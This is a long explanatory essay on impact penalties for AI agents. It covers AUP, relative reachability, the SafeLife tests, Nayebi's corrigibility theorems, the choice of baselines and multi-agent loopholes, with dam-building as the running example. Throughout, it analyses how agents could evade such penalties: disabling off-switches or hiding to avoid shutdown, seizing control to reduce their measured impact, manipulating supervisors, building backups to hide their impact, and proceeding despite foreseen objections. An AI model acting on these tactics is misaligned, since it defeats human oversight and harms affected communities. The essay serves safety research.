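R_spec is the reward that the designer wrote down. The baseline, b_t, is the default state of the world at time t, usually the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. The distance d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and the penalty weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of distance. The weight also has to convert units, since the reward may be measured in paperclips and the distance in something else.

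A flat ban on irreversible change would be simpler than a penalty, but it would rule out making the omelette in Krakovna and colleagues' example. A penalty allows the omelette if the reward is high enough, but a large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty for ruining a river.

The choice of baseline causes trouble of its own, especially for large projects. The distance d is where the proposals differ most.

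### Worlds with and without the AI

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) is an early attempt to define d. Its objective is U = u − μR, where u is the task reward, R is the penalty and μ corresponds to λ. The baseline is a world in which the AI never turned on. To make that world possible, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X means the signal got through, and ¬X means it didn't.

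Comparing the two worlds atom by atom would be useless, because everything the AI does moves some atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe each world by millions or billions of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of all these values in world w, one possible penalty is

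R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The AI estimates how likely each combination of values is if the AI is on and if it is off. The penalty is the largest difference between the two estimates for any combination.

Most of the facts are unrelated to the task and needn't matter to people. They serve to detect large changes to the world. An AI could take over a country's mines without affecting the air pressure in Dhaka, but it could hardly avoid affecting at least one of a billion varied facts. Nobody has to measure these facts, because the AI works from its own predictions. The designers do have to leave out facts that reveal whether the AI is on, such as its electricity use.

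Armstrong and Levinstein offer this formula only as an example, and it has a flaw. Suppose there are 30 yes-or-no facts, and every combination of answers is equally likely without the AI. There are about a billion combinations, so each has a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI forces one fact to be "yes", half of the combinations become twice as likely and the rest become impossible. No probability has changed by more than about one in a billion, so R is practically zero, even though the AI completely controls one of the facts. Adding up all the changes in probability and halving the total would give 0.5, which reflects the AI's effect much better.

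They also suggest measures that don't need a list of facts. One is the expected difference the AI makes to a large set of different utility functions. Another starts from the idea that a 19th-century Londoner who left no trace probably had very little impact. By analogy, an AI has a low impact if an observer fifty years later would need a great deal of evidence to tell whether it had ever been on, which rules out an AI that built a large dam.

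### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues measure what the agent has put out of reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y under policy π, and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ is 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach 0. Relative reachability then compares the current state s_t with the baseline s′_t:

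d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| possible states. It includes only losses, so making a state easier to reach earns the agent nothing.

A room with three vases, each either whole or broken, has eight states. If γ is set to 1, each state counts as either reachable or not, and all eight are reachable while the vases are whole. After the agent breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking the second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875. This measure improves on the older one, which reached its maximum when the first vase broke.

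But the penalty grows more slowly with each vase broken. In a room with a hundred vases, the tenth would add about 0.001 and the hundredth almost nothing, so an agent that had already broken ten would again have little reason to spare the rest. This happens because the formula gives every state the same weight.

The calculation also becomes enormous. A world with 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states and therefore about a billion billion pairs of states.

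### Counting the goals an agent can still pursue

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses goals instead of states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) consider a designer who has written the wrong reward function and wants to be able to correct it later. Nobody knows yet what the right function is, but damage that makes it harder to pursue will usually make many other goals harder to pursue too. A wrecked machine, for example, makes it harder to manufacture almost anything. So if the agent protects its ability to pursue a varied set of goals, it will probably protect its ability to pursue the right one.

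The designer gives the agent a set of these auxiliary goals, which can even be random. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

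Dividing by the scale makes the penalty a share of what the agent could have achieved by doing nothing, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one goal for every state. But a designer can choose other goals, and with one goal for each vase, breaking the hundredth vase would add as much to the penalty as breaking the first.

AUP penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that expects somebody to switch it off. If it hides in the factory, it will be able to pursue every goal better than it could when switched off. A penalty on losses alone would ignore this gain, but AUP penalises it. The same rule should discourage an agent from building a thousand unnecessary power stations, even if building them harmed nothing, because they would help it to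 pursue almost any goal.

### Choosing the penalty weight

In an invented example, an agent cools a data centre and earns more reward the colder the chips are. It can do nothing, run the cooling normally or cause an ice age. The first three rows of the table show how much of each of its three auxiliary goals it could still achieve.

| | Do nothing | Normal cooling | Ice age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing wheat | 10 | 10 | 1 |
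| Moving freight by river | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Storing ice | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Total change | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Total change / 30 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.567 |
| Task reward | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The scale is 30, the sum of the first column. Normal cooling uses a little of the electricity that the agent would need to store ice. The ice age ruins the wheat and blocks the rivers. It also makes ice easier to store, which counts as a change too.

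Without a penalty, the agent causes the ice age, because 1.2 is more than 1.0. Normal cooling has to beat both of the other plans:

- It beats the ice age if 1.0 − λ/30 > 1.2 − 17λ/30. That simplifies to 16λ/30 > 0.2, so λ must be more than 0.375.
- It beats doing nothing if 1.0 − λ/30 > 0, so λ must be less than 30.

Any λ between 0.375 and 30 therefore works. The upper limit is 80 times the lower one, so a designer could find a suitable value fairly easily.

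The range is this wide only because the agent gets so little extra reward for causing an ice age. If the reward for an ice age were 16, λ would have to be between 28.1 and 30, and if it were more than 17, no value of λ would work. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore require the task reward to have an upper limit that the agent can come close to without much difficulty. If the agent already gets nearly the maximum reward for ordinary cooling, it can't get much more by causing a catastrophe.

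They also warn against finding the weight by experiment. The obvious method is to start with a very high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Suppose the ice age earns 16 and the designer halves λ from 100 to 50 and then to 25. At 50 the agent still does nothing, and at 25 it causes the ice age, because the designer has skipped the safe values in between.

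### Leaving the world fit for later tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the agent a bonus instead of a penalty. They argue that side effects matter because people may want other things done in the same world later. If the robot breaks the vase today, nobody can ask it to put flowers in the vase tomorrow. The bonus is

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ_i F(i) · E[γ^(N_i(s))]

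F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, which the researchers set equal for all possible tasks. N_i(s) is the number of steps task i would take from state s, so the bonus is larger when the agent leaves the world in a state where more tasks can be done quickly. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. The weight β sets how much later tasks matter compared with the current one, and the researchers use the highest β that still lets the agent finish its current task.

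Under this version, an agent would take somebody's lunch away, because food that a person has eaten is no use for later tasks. To prevent this, the researchers run a second, imaginary agent that follows the default course of action, and replace N_i(s) with the larger of the two agents' step counts. If the person would have eaten the lunch anyway, tasks that need it are not counted, so the agent gains nothing by taking it.

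This provably removes the incentive to interfere in a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result. In such a world, the bonus also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. The proof doesn't cover dam building, because rivers and weather are not deterministic.

### Tests on small grids

The main experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used agents that were tiny by today's standards. Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with only dozens of states. The agent could move in four directions or stay still, for up to 20 steps. It earned 1 point for completing the task, and causing the side effect subtracted 2 points from a hidden score. AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67.

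| Unwanted behaviour | Ordinary agent avoided it | Relative reachability avoided it | AUP avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bumping into a person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disabling the off-switch | No | No | Yes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

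The comparison makes AUP look slightly better than it is. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains. The AUP agent in the table also had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version without a model disabled the off-switch because it compared each action with only one step of doing nothing, and so missed most of the delayed effect.

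Five random goals were enough to protect the crate, although none was designed to. This supports the idea that damage to one goal usually damages others. When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never finished the task. Reaching the target ended the game, so the agent could no longer pursue any of the auxiliary goals. Before weighting, the penalty for this equalled the scale, so finishing earned a reward of 1 − λ, which is negative.

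The future-task bonus did about as well on similar grids, as long as the computer could calculate it exactly. The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per game.

| Unwanted behaviour | No bonus | Exact bonus | Approximate bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a person's sushi | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Breaking a vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Pushing a box into a corner | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Getting boxes stuck, two boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
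| Getting boxes stuck, three boxes | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

An approximate bonus, estimated by a small neural network, prevented about two thirds of the damage in the last game, where the exact method was impossible. A building site is far more complex than a grid with three boxes and three coins, so any real use would depend on approximations.

### A larger test

In Conway's Game of Life, the squares of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) turned the game into a test for side effects, *SafeLife 1.0*, with billions of possible states. They thought relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds this large.

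Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on this challenge in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Their agents earned points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The levels also contained green patterns, which didn't affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

AUP had a single auxiliary goal, which nobody designed with green cells in mind. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make this number large. The agent spent a million steps learning how large it could make the number, then 3.9 million steps learning the real task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one that learned the same tasks without a penalty.

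| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

This success is surprising because the auxiliary goal had no obvious connection with the green patterns. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. They also tried a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The agent trained with that penalty did less damage than AUP in two of the tasks, but it earned less reward, and it usually earned none when new cells appeared at random.

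The evidence has weak points. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and they tested the agents in the table on the same levels used for training. They also chose AUP's settings on the first task, where it did best. In further runs of that task, some agents met a new level in every game, and agents with AUP still did less damage than agents with no penalty at every setting the researchers tried. But four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of what the theory suggests, and the agent stopped moving when λ was too high.

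Even the best result left more than a quarter of the damage. If an industry doubled in size every year and damage grew with it, a penalty this effective would keep total damage below its original level for less than two years.

Few researchers seem to have repeated these experiments with newer systems. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also tested a method on SafeLife, because earlier work had mostly used simple grids. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted AUP to language-model agents. Their method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker models and raises λ after each harmful action. They say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which is a serious limitation for construction on a planetary scale.

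### Ranking low impact above the task

In all of these methods, a sufficiently large task reward can buy any amount of change. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to prevent this by ranking five objectives. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. In order of priority, Nayebi's agent has to:

1. wait for a person's approval before acting
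2. keep its off-switch working
3. tell the truth
4. have a low impact, measured by a version of AUP for agents that can't observe the whole world
5. do its task

The total score is α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with weights so unequal that the task can't outbid the objectives above it. For low impact, the condition is

α₄ > (2B / c) · α₅

where the task reward always lies between −B and B, and c is the smallest impact penalty above zero.

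In the data-centre example, B is 1.2 and c is 1/30, so α₄ has to be more than 72 times α₅. That is equivalent to a λ above 72. The agent already stops cooling at a λ of 30, so if it chose among the three plans itself, it would do nothing. Nayebi's agent would ask a person instead, and the cooling would go ahead if the person agreed.

Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy for such an agent is always to ask first, leave the off-switch alone, tell the truth and cause no measured impact. The proof assumes that an option with no measured impact exists. Asking permission may be one, but building a dam always has a measured impact.

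The proof also takes the impact measure as given, so if the measure leaves out groundwater, the guarantee doesn't cover it. Nayebi constructs a case in which an obedient agent meets every requirement and still does harm, because the person in charge approves everything.

A second theorem allows for imperfect training and shows that the chance of a violation in one round is at most a constant times the size of the errors in the learned objectives and in the agent's planning. A third extends this to many rounds and to copies the agent makes of itself, but it applies only to agents that hardly look ahead. Let γ now be the weight the agent gives to reward one step later, relative to reward now. The theorem requires each objective's safety margin to exceed 2Mγ / (1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth. The margin for low impact is less than α₄, while M is more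 than 4α₄ because the three weights above α₄ are all larger, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. If each step were a year, harm five years away would count less than 1/59,000 as much as harm now. Nayebi acknowledges part of this problem, noting that larger weights alone are not enough once γ reaches 1/2, and suggests clipping the rewards.

Nayebi also shows that no computer program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break these rules. The proof uses the halting problem, which is that no general method can tell whether a given program will eventually stop. For any program, one can build an agent that breaks the rules if and only if that program stops. A checker that worked for every agent and environment would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

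Someone could still prove that a particular, carefully designed agent is safe. This limit matters most for an agent of unknown design, such as one a hacker has altered. Nayebi proves that a fast randomised method can check an agent if the inspector asks only whether it will break the rules within a fixed number of steps. For a dam, though, the inspector would have to choose a period long enough to include harm that might take decades to appear.

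## Do impact penalties work for very large projects?

A dam that supplies a city with water changes a whole valley, and the people who ordered it want most of that change. An impact penalty weak enough to let an AI system build the dam may therefore be too weak to stop it from building carelessly.

Suppose a city orders either a field of wells or a dam, and the agent earns 50 points for supplying the water either way (all figures here are invented). At either site, it can dump its waste into a stream, which saves money worth 2 points and adds 10 units of change.

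| | Wells | Dam |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the world, in units | 20 | 500 |
| The clean project beats doing nothing if λ is below | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| The clean project beats tipping waste if λ is above | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Any penalty weight λ between 0.2 and 2.5 gets the wells built without harmful shortcuts, but no weight gets the dam built without them. Increasing the reward for delivering water would help prevent shortcuts that only save money, but it would also strengthen the agent's incentive to take any shortcut that makes delivery more reliable.

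Armstrong and Levinstein suspect that there may be no safe weight for the impact penalty, even for small tasks. People would report and discuss the mere fact that a very capable AI had done something, and this could affect economic policy or later AI development. If the AI can predict such effects, it may have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

In 2019 Daniel Filan, then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, collected test cases for impact penalties. Each describes a situation and how people would want a low-impact system to behave in it. Three resemble problems in large construction projects.

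| Situation | Wanted behaviour | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| A system can cool a data centre normally or by causing an ice age | Cool it normally | Any inaction baseline, if the penalty counts displaced air molecules |
| A system can cool a data centre normally, which shifts some hurricanes, or steer hurricanes at industrial countries to cut their emissions | Cool it normally | Any inaction baseline, if the penalty counts only the number of hurricanes |
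| A system has nearly finished a nuclear plant, which will soon start running without its safety features | Add the safety features | A baseline that starts afresh at every step |

### When every action changes the weather

The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences grow into large ones. Switching on a fan eventually moves almost every air molecule away from where it would otherwise have been. An ice age does the same, so a penalty that counts displaced molecules is equally large for both.

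In the earlier example, normal cooling earned 1.0 and the ice age 1.2. If both carry a penalty of 1,000, they score −999.0 and −998.8, so the agent does nothing, which scores 0. If the designer gradually lowers the penalty weight, the agent starts to act when the penalty falls just below 1.2, and it chooses the ice age.

*Low impact* (Yudkowsky, 2016) points out that early tests might not reveal this problem. A weak system may have a simple model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things, so the penalty steers it towards plans with few side effects. A more capable system may realise that every action affects everything. The penalty then no longer distinguishes between plans, perhaps at a point when people can no longer shut the system down.

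The usual remedy is to measure coarse facts, such as a region's average temperature, which an ice age changes far more than a fan does. Armstrong and Levinstein's method does this. It compares the AI's predictions, so a hurricane that nobody could have foreseen hardly adds to the measured impact.

In a simple model, a hurricane reaches Florida if an odd number of 1,001 independent small disturbances occur. The agent controls one of them and is 99% sure whether each of the others will occur. Its choice can decide whether the hurricane arrives, but it changes the agent's predicted probability of a hurricane by only 0.98^1000, or about two in a billion.

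The protection weakens as the agent's forecasts improve. If the agent is 99.99% sure about each disturbance, its choice changes the probability by 0.9998^1000, or 82%. The real atmosphere has vastly more than 1,000 disturbances, so nobody is close to predicting whether running a fan will cause a hurricane. But a large builder's effects on rivers, prices and towns are predictable without such forecasts.

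Counting only foreseeable effects also creates a loophole. Yudkowsky asks whether an AI could then release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. The penalty would catch some of these cases if its designers had included coarse facts, such as the total number of deaths, in what it measures.

The hurricane test is harder, because steering hurricanes at cities leaves the total number of hurricanes about the same. A designer can add "hurricanes that hit cities" to the list of facts, but only after deciding that hitting a city is worse than hitting empty land. A designer who didn't think of hurricanes would have to hope that the damage changed some other fact on the list, such as a country's electricity use.

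Armstrong and Levinstein described an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter, where the choice between apricots and biscuits decides a close election. They argued that this shouldn't count as a high impact, because many other minor things could have swung the vote. Filan was less sure, since an AI allowed to decide many close calls could push the world a long way in whatever direction suited it. A construction system would often face close calls, such as choosing between two towns that are almost equally good sites for a bridge.

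### Compared with what?

In the nuclear plant example, a release of radiation would clearly be large, but whether preventing it counts as an impact depends on the baseline. There are three common baselines.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began | To stop changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | To cancel the benefits of its own work |
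| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would become if the agent stopped acting now | To leave alone any harm it has already set in motion |

The starting state is the least suitable baseline for a long project. Over the ten years it takes to build a dam, people move house, plant different crops and have children. An agent with this baseline would have a reason to prevent these changes.

With an inaction baseline, the agent isn't penalized for changes that would have happened anyway. However, it can reduce its penalty by undoing what it has achieved, which is called *offsetting*. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the world's death rate where it was, which would mean killing other people. An agent that irrigated a dry plain could similarly bring the harvest back to its old level by ruining crops elsewhere. In these cases, offsetting defeats the purpose of the task.

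People want other kinds of offsetting, such as adding safety features to the nuclear plant or replanting a forest after clearing a site. If the plant itself counts as 10 units of change, the safety features as 2 and a release of radiation as 100, the two baselines rank the agent's choices in opposite orders.

| | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the plant as it is | 110 | 0 |
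| Add the safety features | 12 | 102 |

The inaction baseline has no plant and no radiation, so leaving the plant unsafe counts as a change of 110. The stepwise baseline is what would happen if the agent stopped now, which includes the release. Preventing the release therefore counts as a change of 100, on top of the 2 for the safety features.

Researchers introduced the stepwise baseline partly to prevent harmful offsetting. Once cancer patients are living longer, their survival is part of the baseline, and killing other people would add to the penalty. But the same rule makes the coming radiation part of the baseline. AUP can fail in the same way, since its formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

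An agent that planned ahead might never get into this position. Loading the fuel and then stopping would lead to a release, so the penalty would give the agent a reason to install the safety features first. Planning helps much less with dangers that appear halfway through. At Vajont, the crack in the mountainside opened while the company was filling the reservoir. If an agent with a stepwise baseline had been in charge and had predicted the landslide only then, it would have incurred a penalty for preventing it.

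"Doing nothing" is also a poor standard for an agent that is already running something. Krakovna and colleagues note that a stepwise baseline doesn't penalise an agent for side effects that inaction would also cause. A car on a highway would crash if it did nothing, so it gets no extra penalty for crashing on purpose. They suggest "following the road" as a better default for a car, but they say such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task. An agent operating a dam would also need a default, perhaps "keep the water below this level and open the gates in a flood", and somebody who understood dams would have to write it.

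### Holding the world still

An agent that is penalized for every change has a reason to control whatever might change, so the penalty could cause the expansion it was supposed to prevent. Yudkowsky's *Low impact* gives several examples. The AI might build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather. It might alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have without it, or spread across the galaxies to keep everything there on its expected course.

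One argument that impact penalties can work is that the agent can always do nothing. Suppose its task reward lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing carries no penalty. Then it will never choose a plan with a penalty above 1, because doing nothing would score better. Taking over the world would require mines, factories and a lot of machinery, and almost any reasonable measure of impact would detect those. The designer needs a measure that reliably gives a takeover a penalty above 1 and gives at least one useful plan a penalty smaller than its task reward.

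This reply is sound if doing nothing incurs no penalty, which again depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on, the agent has already changed something by the time it makes its first choice, because its owners have a working machine and will react to that even if it does nothing.

Suppose those reactions cause 1 unit of change a year for a century. A takeover would cause 30 units in its first year, and the agent would then keep the world on its old course.

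| | Total over the century | Largest in any year |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing after being switched on | 100 | 1 |
| Take over and hold the world on course | 30 | 30 |

If the penalty adds up the changes over time, an agent that takes over receives a smaller penalty. Armstrong has suggested penalizing the largest change at any moment instead, so that an agent can't reduce its penalty by seizing control first and tidying up afterwards. Another solution is to compare the agent with one that is on but gives no output, so that staying silent once again incurs no penalty.

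Yudkowsky's worry is therefore a serious objection to some formulas and a weak one to others. It also assumes an agent that can keep the world on course, and even a civilisation of such agents would struggle to control the weather. A milder version seems much more likely, such as an agent building enormous reservoirs to keep a river's flow steady.

### Making room for the change people want

A designer could exempt whatever follows from the task's success from the impact penalty. An agent that builds a dam would then have no reason to ruin the fields it irrigates. But the exemption would also cover harms that follow from the dam's success, such as trapping the silt that a delta needs and blocking migrating fish. Yudkowsky makes the same point with an AI that has to paint every car pink. The designer exempts the consequences of the paint so that the AI isn't penalized when owners notice it,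 and the AI uses microscopic pink machines that keep copying themselves as the paint.

He considers exempting only the consequences that *most* ways of doing the task would have. This seems to work for painting a car, where it would exempt the owner noticing but not the creation of self-copying machines. But if an AI had to shut down a nuclear plant, the rule would excuse as much radioactivity as a typical shutdown releases, even though people would want the AI to release as little as possible. It would also excuse a large dam's harm to fish, since most large dams harm them.

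A narrower approach is to list the approved consequences. For a cancer cure, the list might include people feeling healthier and a larger population using more resources. If somebody leaves a benefit off the list, the agent may refuse the task or try to suppress the benefit. That omission is usually easier to notice before building starts than a gap in a list of forbidden harms. But suppressing a benefit could also be violent if, for example, the agent killed people to stop a cancer cure from increasing the population.

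Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a way to get advice from a low-impact AI. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if it were off, a stock would be chosen at random instead. A year later, the AI's owners announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announce that it did, with the AI on or off. A random choice would lead to that announcement one time in a thousand, and the AI has to make its world resemble the one in which the random choice won.

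The method could help a government choose among a thousand possible dam sites. The AI would make a good choice much more likely while having little reason to interfere with anything else. But the method compares two worlds that both contain a dam, so it leaves out the harm that dams usually do. It limits what the AI does, and people still have to decide whether to build.

### Two coordinates for a laser

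Armstrong and Levinstein split a task between two AIs, Alice and Bob, to produce a large effect on purpose. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a correctly aimed laser can deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not help because saving the planet is an enormous impact.

Alice supplies the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Alice's objective counts only the worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the vertical coordinate is wrong and the laser misses regardless of her answer, so giving the correct horizontal coordinate has almost no impact. Bob's objective likewise counts only the worlds in which Alice is off. Both give correct answers, and since both are actually on, the laser hits the asteroid.

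Each AI still has to avoid other large effects in the scenarios its penalty covers. If Alice would escape and seize a power station while Bob is off, her penalty counts that in full. The designers get the one large effect that requires both AIs, without having to describe everything they don't want.

This works only while the AIs can't observe each other. If Alice were a robot that could walk around, she would see that Bob was on, although her objective covers only worlds in which he is off. Armstrong and Levinstein say her behaviour would probably become undefined. They also worry that she could leave behind a program that does nothing if Bob is off and starts a nuclear war if he is on. This program would have a low impact by her own measure, because that measure covers only worlds in which Bob is off.

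A commenter on *link paper on reduced impact ideas*, an online discussion of the proposal, doubted that the coordinates would be safe. A program that only does the calculation would be enough if people have a complete mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, but if the AI has to work out the physics for itself, the "correct" coordinate might affect the world in some way nobody intended.

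Aiming a laser is also unusually easy to split into two parts that are each useless alone. A dam would be harder to split, because the designer of its foundations has to know about the wall, thousands of construction decisions depend on one another, and most builders would see the others' work as soon as they arrived at the site.

### When every builder's impact is nil

The structure that makes the laser work can also hide damage. Suppose two AIs are told to build a dam that changes the world by 500 units, and each will finish the job if the other stops.

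| | Change to the world |
|---|---|
| Both AIs work | 500 |
| Only Alice works | 500 |
| Only Bob works | 500 |
| Neither works | 0 |

Alice compares the first row with the third and finds that her impact is zero. Bob compares the first row with the second and finds the same. The valley is flooded, but neither gets a penalty. Yudkowsky credits Armstrong with noticing this problem, and adds that a single agent might create it by building its own backup. The backup seems harmless at first because it only does what the agent would have done anyway. On the next task, each would do the work if the other didn't, so neither appears to have any impact.

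Competing companies are already in this position. If ten contractors bid for a dam, each can truthfully say that someone else will build it if they don't. An inaction baseline would make that excuse part of the objective of every AI in Critch's production web.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI ignore the existence and output of the other AIs. Alice would then compare the second row with the last and count all 500 units. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a patch for one particular problem and don't rule out others.

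An impact penalty doesn't solve the problem of many small effects. If 500 AIs each drill a well that lowers an aquifer by 1 unit, each has a low impact even when it ignores the others, but together they drain the aquifer. To account for this, the penalty would have to compare the world with one in which all 500 stop, and somebody would have to divide the combined impact among them. Water authorities do this when they limit total withdrawals from an aquifer and give each user a share.

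An agent can also avoid an impact penalty by influencing people. In another of Filan's cases, a system predicts one evening that its supervisor will ask it to cause an ice age the next day. To keep its impact low, it could manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. If the designer prevents this by leaving people's decisions out of the impact measure, the system may instead persuade people to do something enormous on its behalf. Filan first thought that every published method failed this supervisor test in its basic form, but he later withdrew his argument that methods with a stepwise baseline fail it. An AI that plans a project over several years will have many chances to influence later instructions.

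### Can "large" do without "harmful"?

Some of these failures are technical. To avoid them, a penalty can measure averages instead of individual molecules, apply to the largest change instead of the total, and count a group of agents together. Yudkowsky's *Low impact* describes another mistake, a proposed penalty containing a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero. The agent would have spent all its effort on scenarios that were almost impossible but carried a nearly infinite penalty. Designers can avoid this by making sure the penalty doesn't grow faster than the probability shrinks.

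The other cases depend on what people want, so better mathematics won't settle them. Adding safety features and killing people to restore the death rate both bring the world back towards its baseline, and only someone who knows what people want can tell which is the repair. The same knowledge is needed to judge that a hurricane over a city is worse than one over empty land, or that a dam's irrigated fields are a benefit and its dead fish a harm.

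Part of the idea may still be independent of human values. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) separates events that matter to almost any agent from those that matter only to some. He also argues that impact depends on what one expected. Learning that the Sun won't soon explode would be momentous for people who had grown up believing it would, but it isn't news to us. Draining an aquifer matters to almost anyone who lives above it, whatever their goals. Flooding a sacred mountain may matter to one community without affecting anyone else's plans, so a measure of general usefulness would probably miss it.

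Paul Christiano, in the discussion attached to *Low impact*, doubted that a separate impact measure was needed. He preferred an agent that predicts whether people would object to a change and avoids the change if they might. If the agent has learned to recognize big changes, and has learned that 1% of them are important, it can treat every new big change as having at least a 1% chance of being important. It should then do at least as well as an agent with a hand-written measure, and better once it learns which big changes people mind. Christiano added that learned concepts had a much better record than hand-written ones and were easier to fit into existing systems.

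Yudkowsky answered that nobody would know what the agent had learned. Its version of "objectionable" might match people's judgments on every training example but fail on a plan unlike any of them, just as certain patterns of static can fool an image classifier. A planner searching for plans that pass the test would tend to find such failures. If people understood what "low impact" meant, they could check whether the agent's version would still work when it gained new abilities.

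Yudkowsky also doubted that human checking would make up for the weaknesses of impact penalties. Suppose ten people can each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 in all. If the agent ranks a catastrophic change as the thousandth most worrying item in its plan, nobody will look at it that day. Christiano's agent must identify which changes deserve attention, but Yudkowsky expected a limited AI to raise far too many false alarms.

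Developers have mostly followed Christiano's approach since then, training models on human language and judgements. But a model can predict an objection and go ahead anyway, as Mythos 5 did in the UK institute's tests, and it can't learn an objection that nobody has thought of.

CFCs are a good example of the second problem. In 1971 and 1972 the scientist James Lovelock measured them in the air on a voyage from Britain to Antarctica, and in 1973 he wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. An AI that had learned from experts at the time would have agreed with him. A cruder measure that counted new gases spreading through the whole atmosphere would have flagged CFCs without any theory of what they did. Sherwood Rowland heard about Lovelock's measurements in 1972 and wondered where the gas would end up, which led him and Molina to discover that CFCs could damage the ozone layer.

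## Can a system be made to optimise less?

Impact penalties change what an agent tries to achieve. Other proposals leave the objective as it is and limit how hard the agent pursues it, which *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents as a number, k. When k is 0, every outcome is as likely as it was without the agent, and as k rises, probability shifts towards the outcomes the agent scores highly. The hope is that an agent with a modest k will do useful work without reaching the extreme plans in which the gaps in its objective matter most.

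### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough. *Satisficing Behavior*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a shopper who decides what would be acceptable, then buys the first thing that meets that standard. Simon thought people mostly choose this way because they can't examine every alternative.

A satisficing agent might accept any plan for a city's water supply that scores at least 7 out of 10. If a small dam scores 7, a large dam 9 and diverting a neighbouring region's river 10, the rule allows all three and doesn't rank them. An agent that considers familiar plans first will probably build the small dam. One that chooses at random from all the acceptable plans may well pick an extreme one if most of them are extreme.

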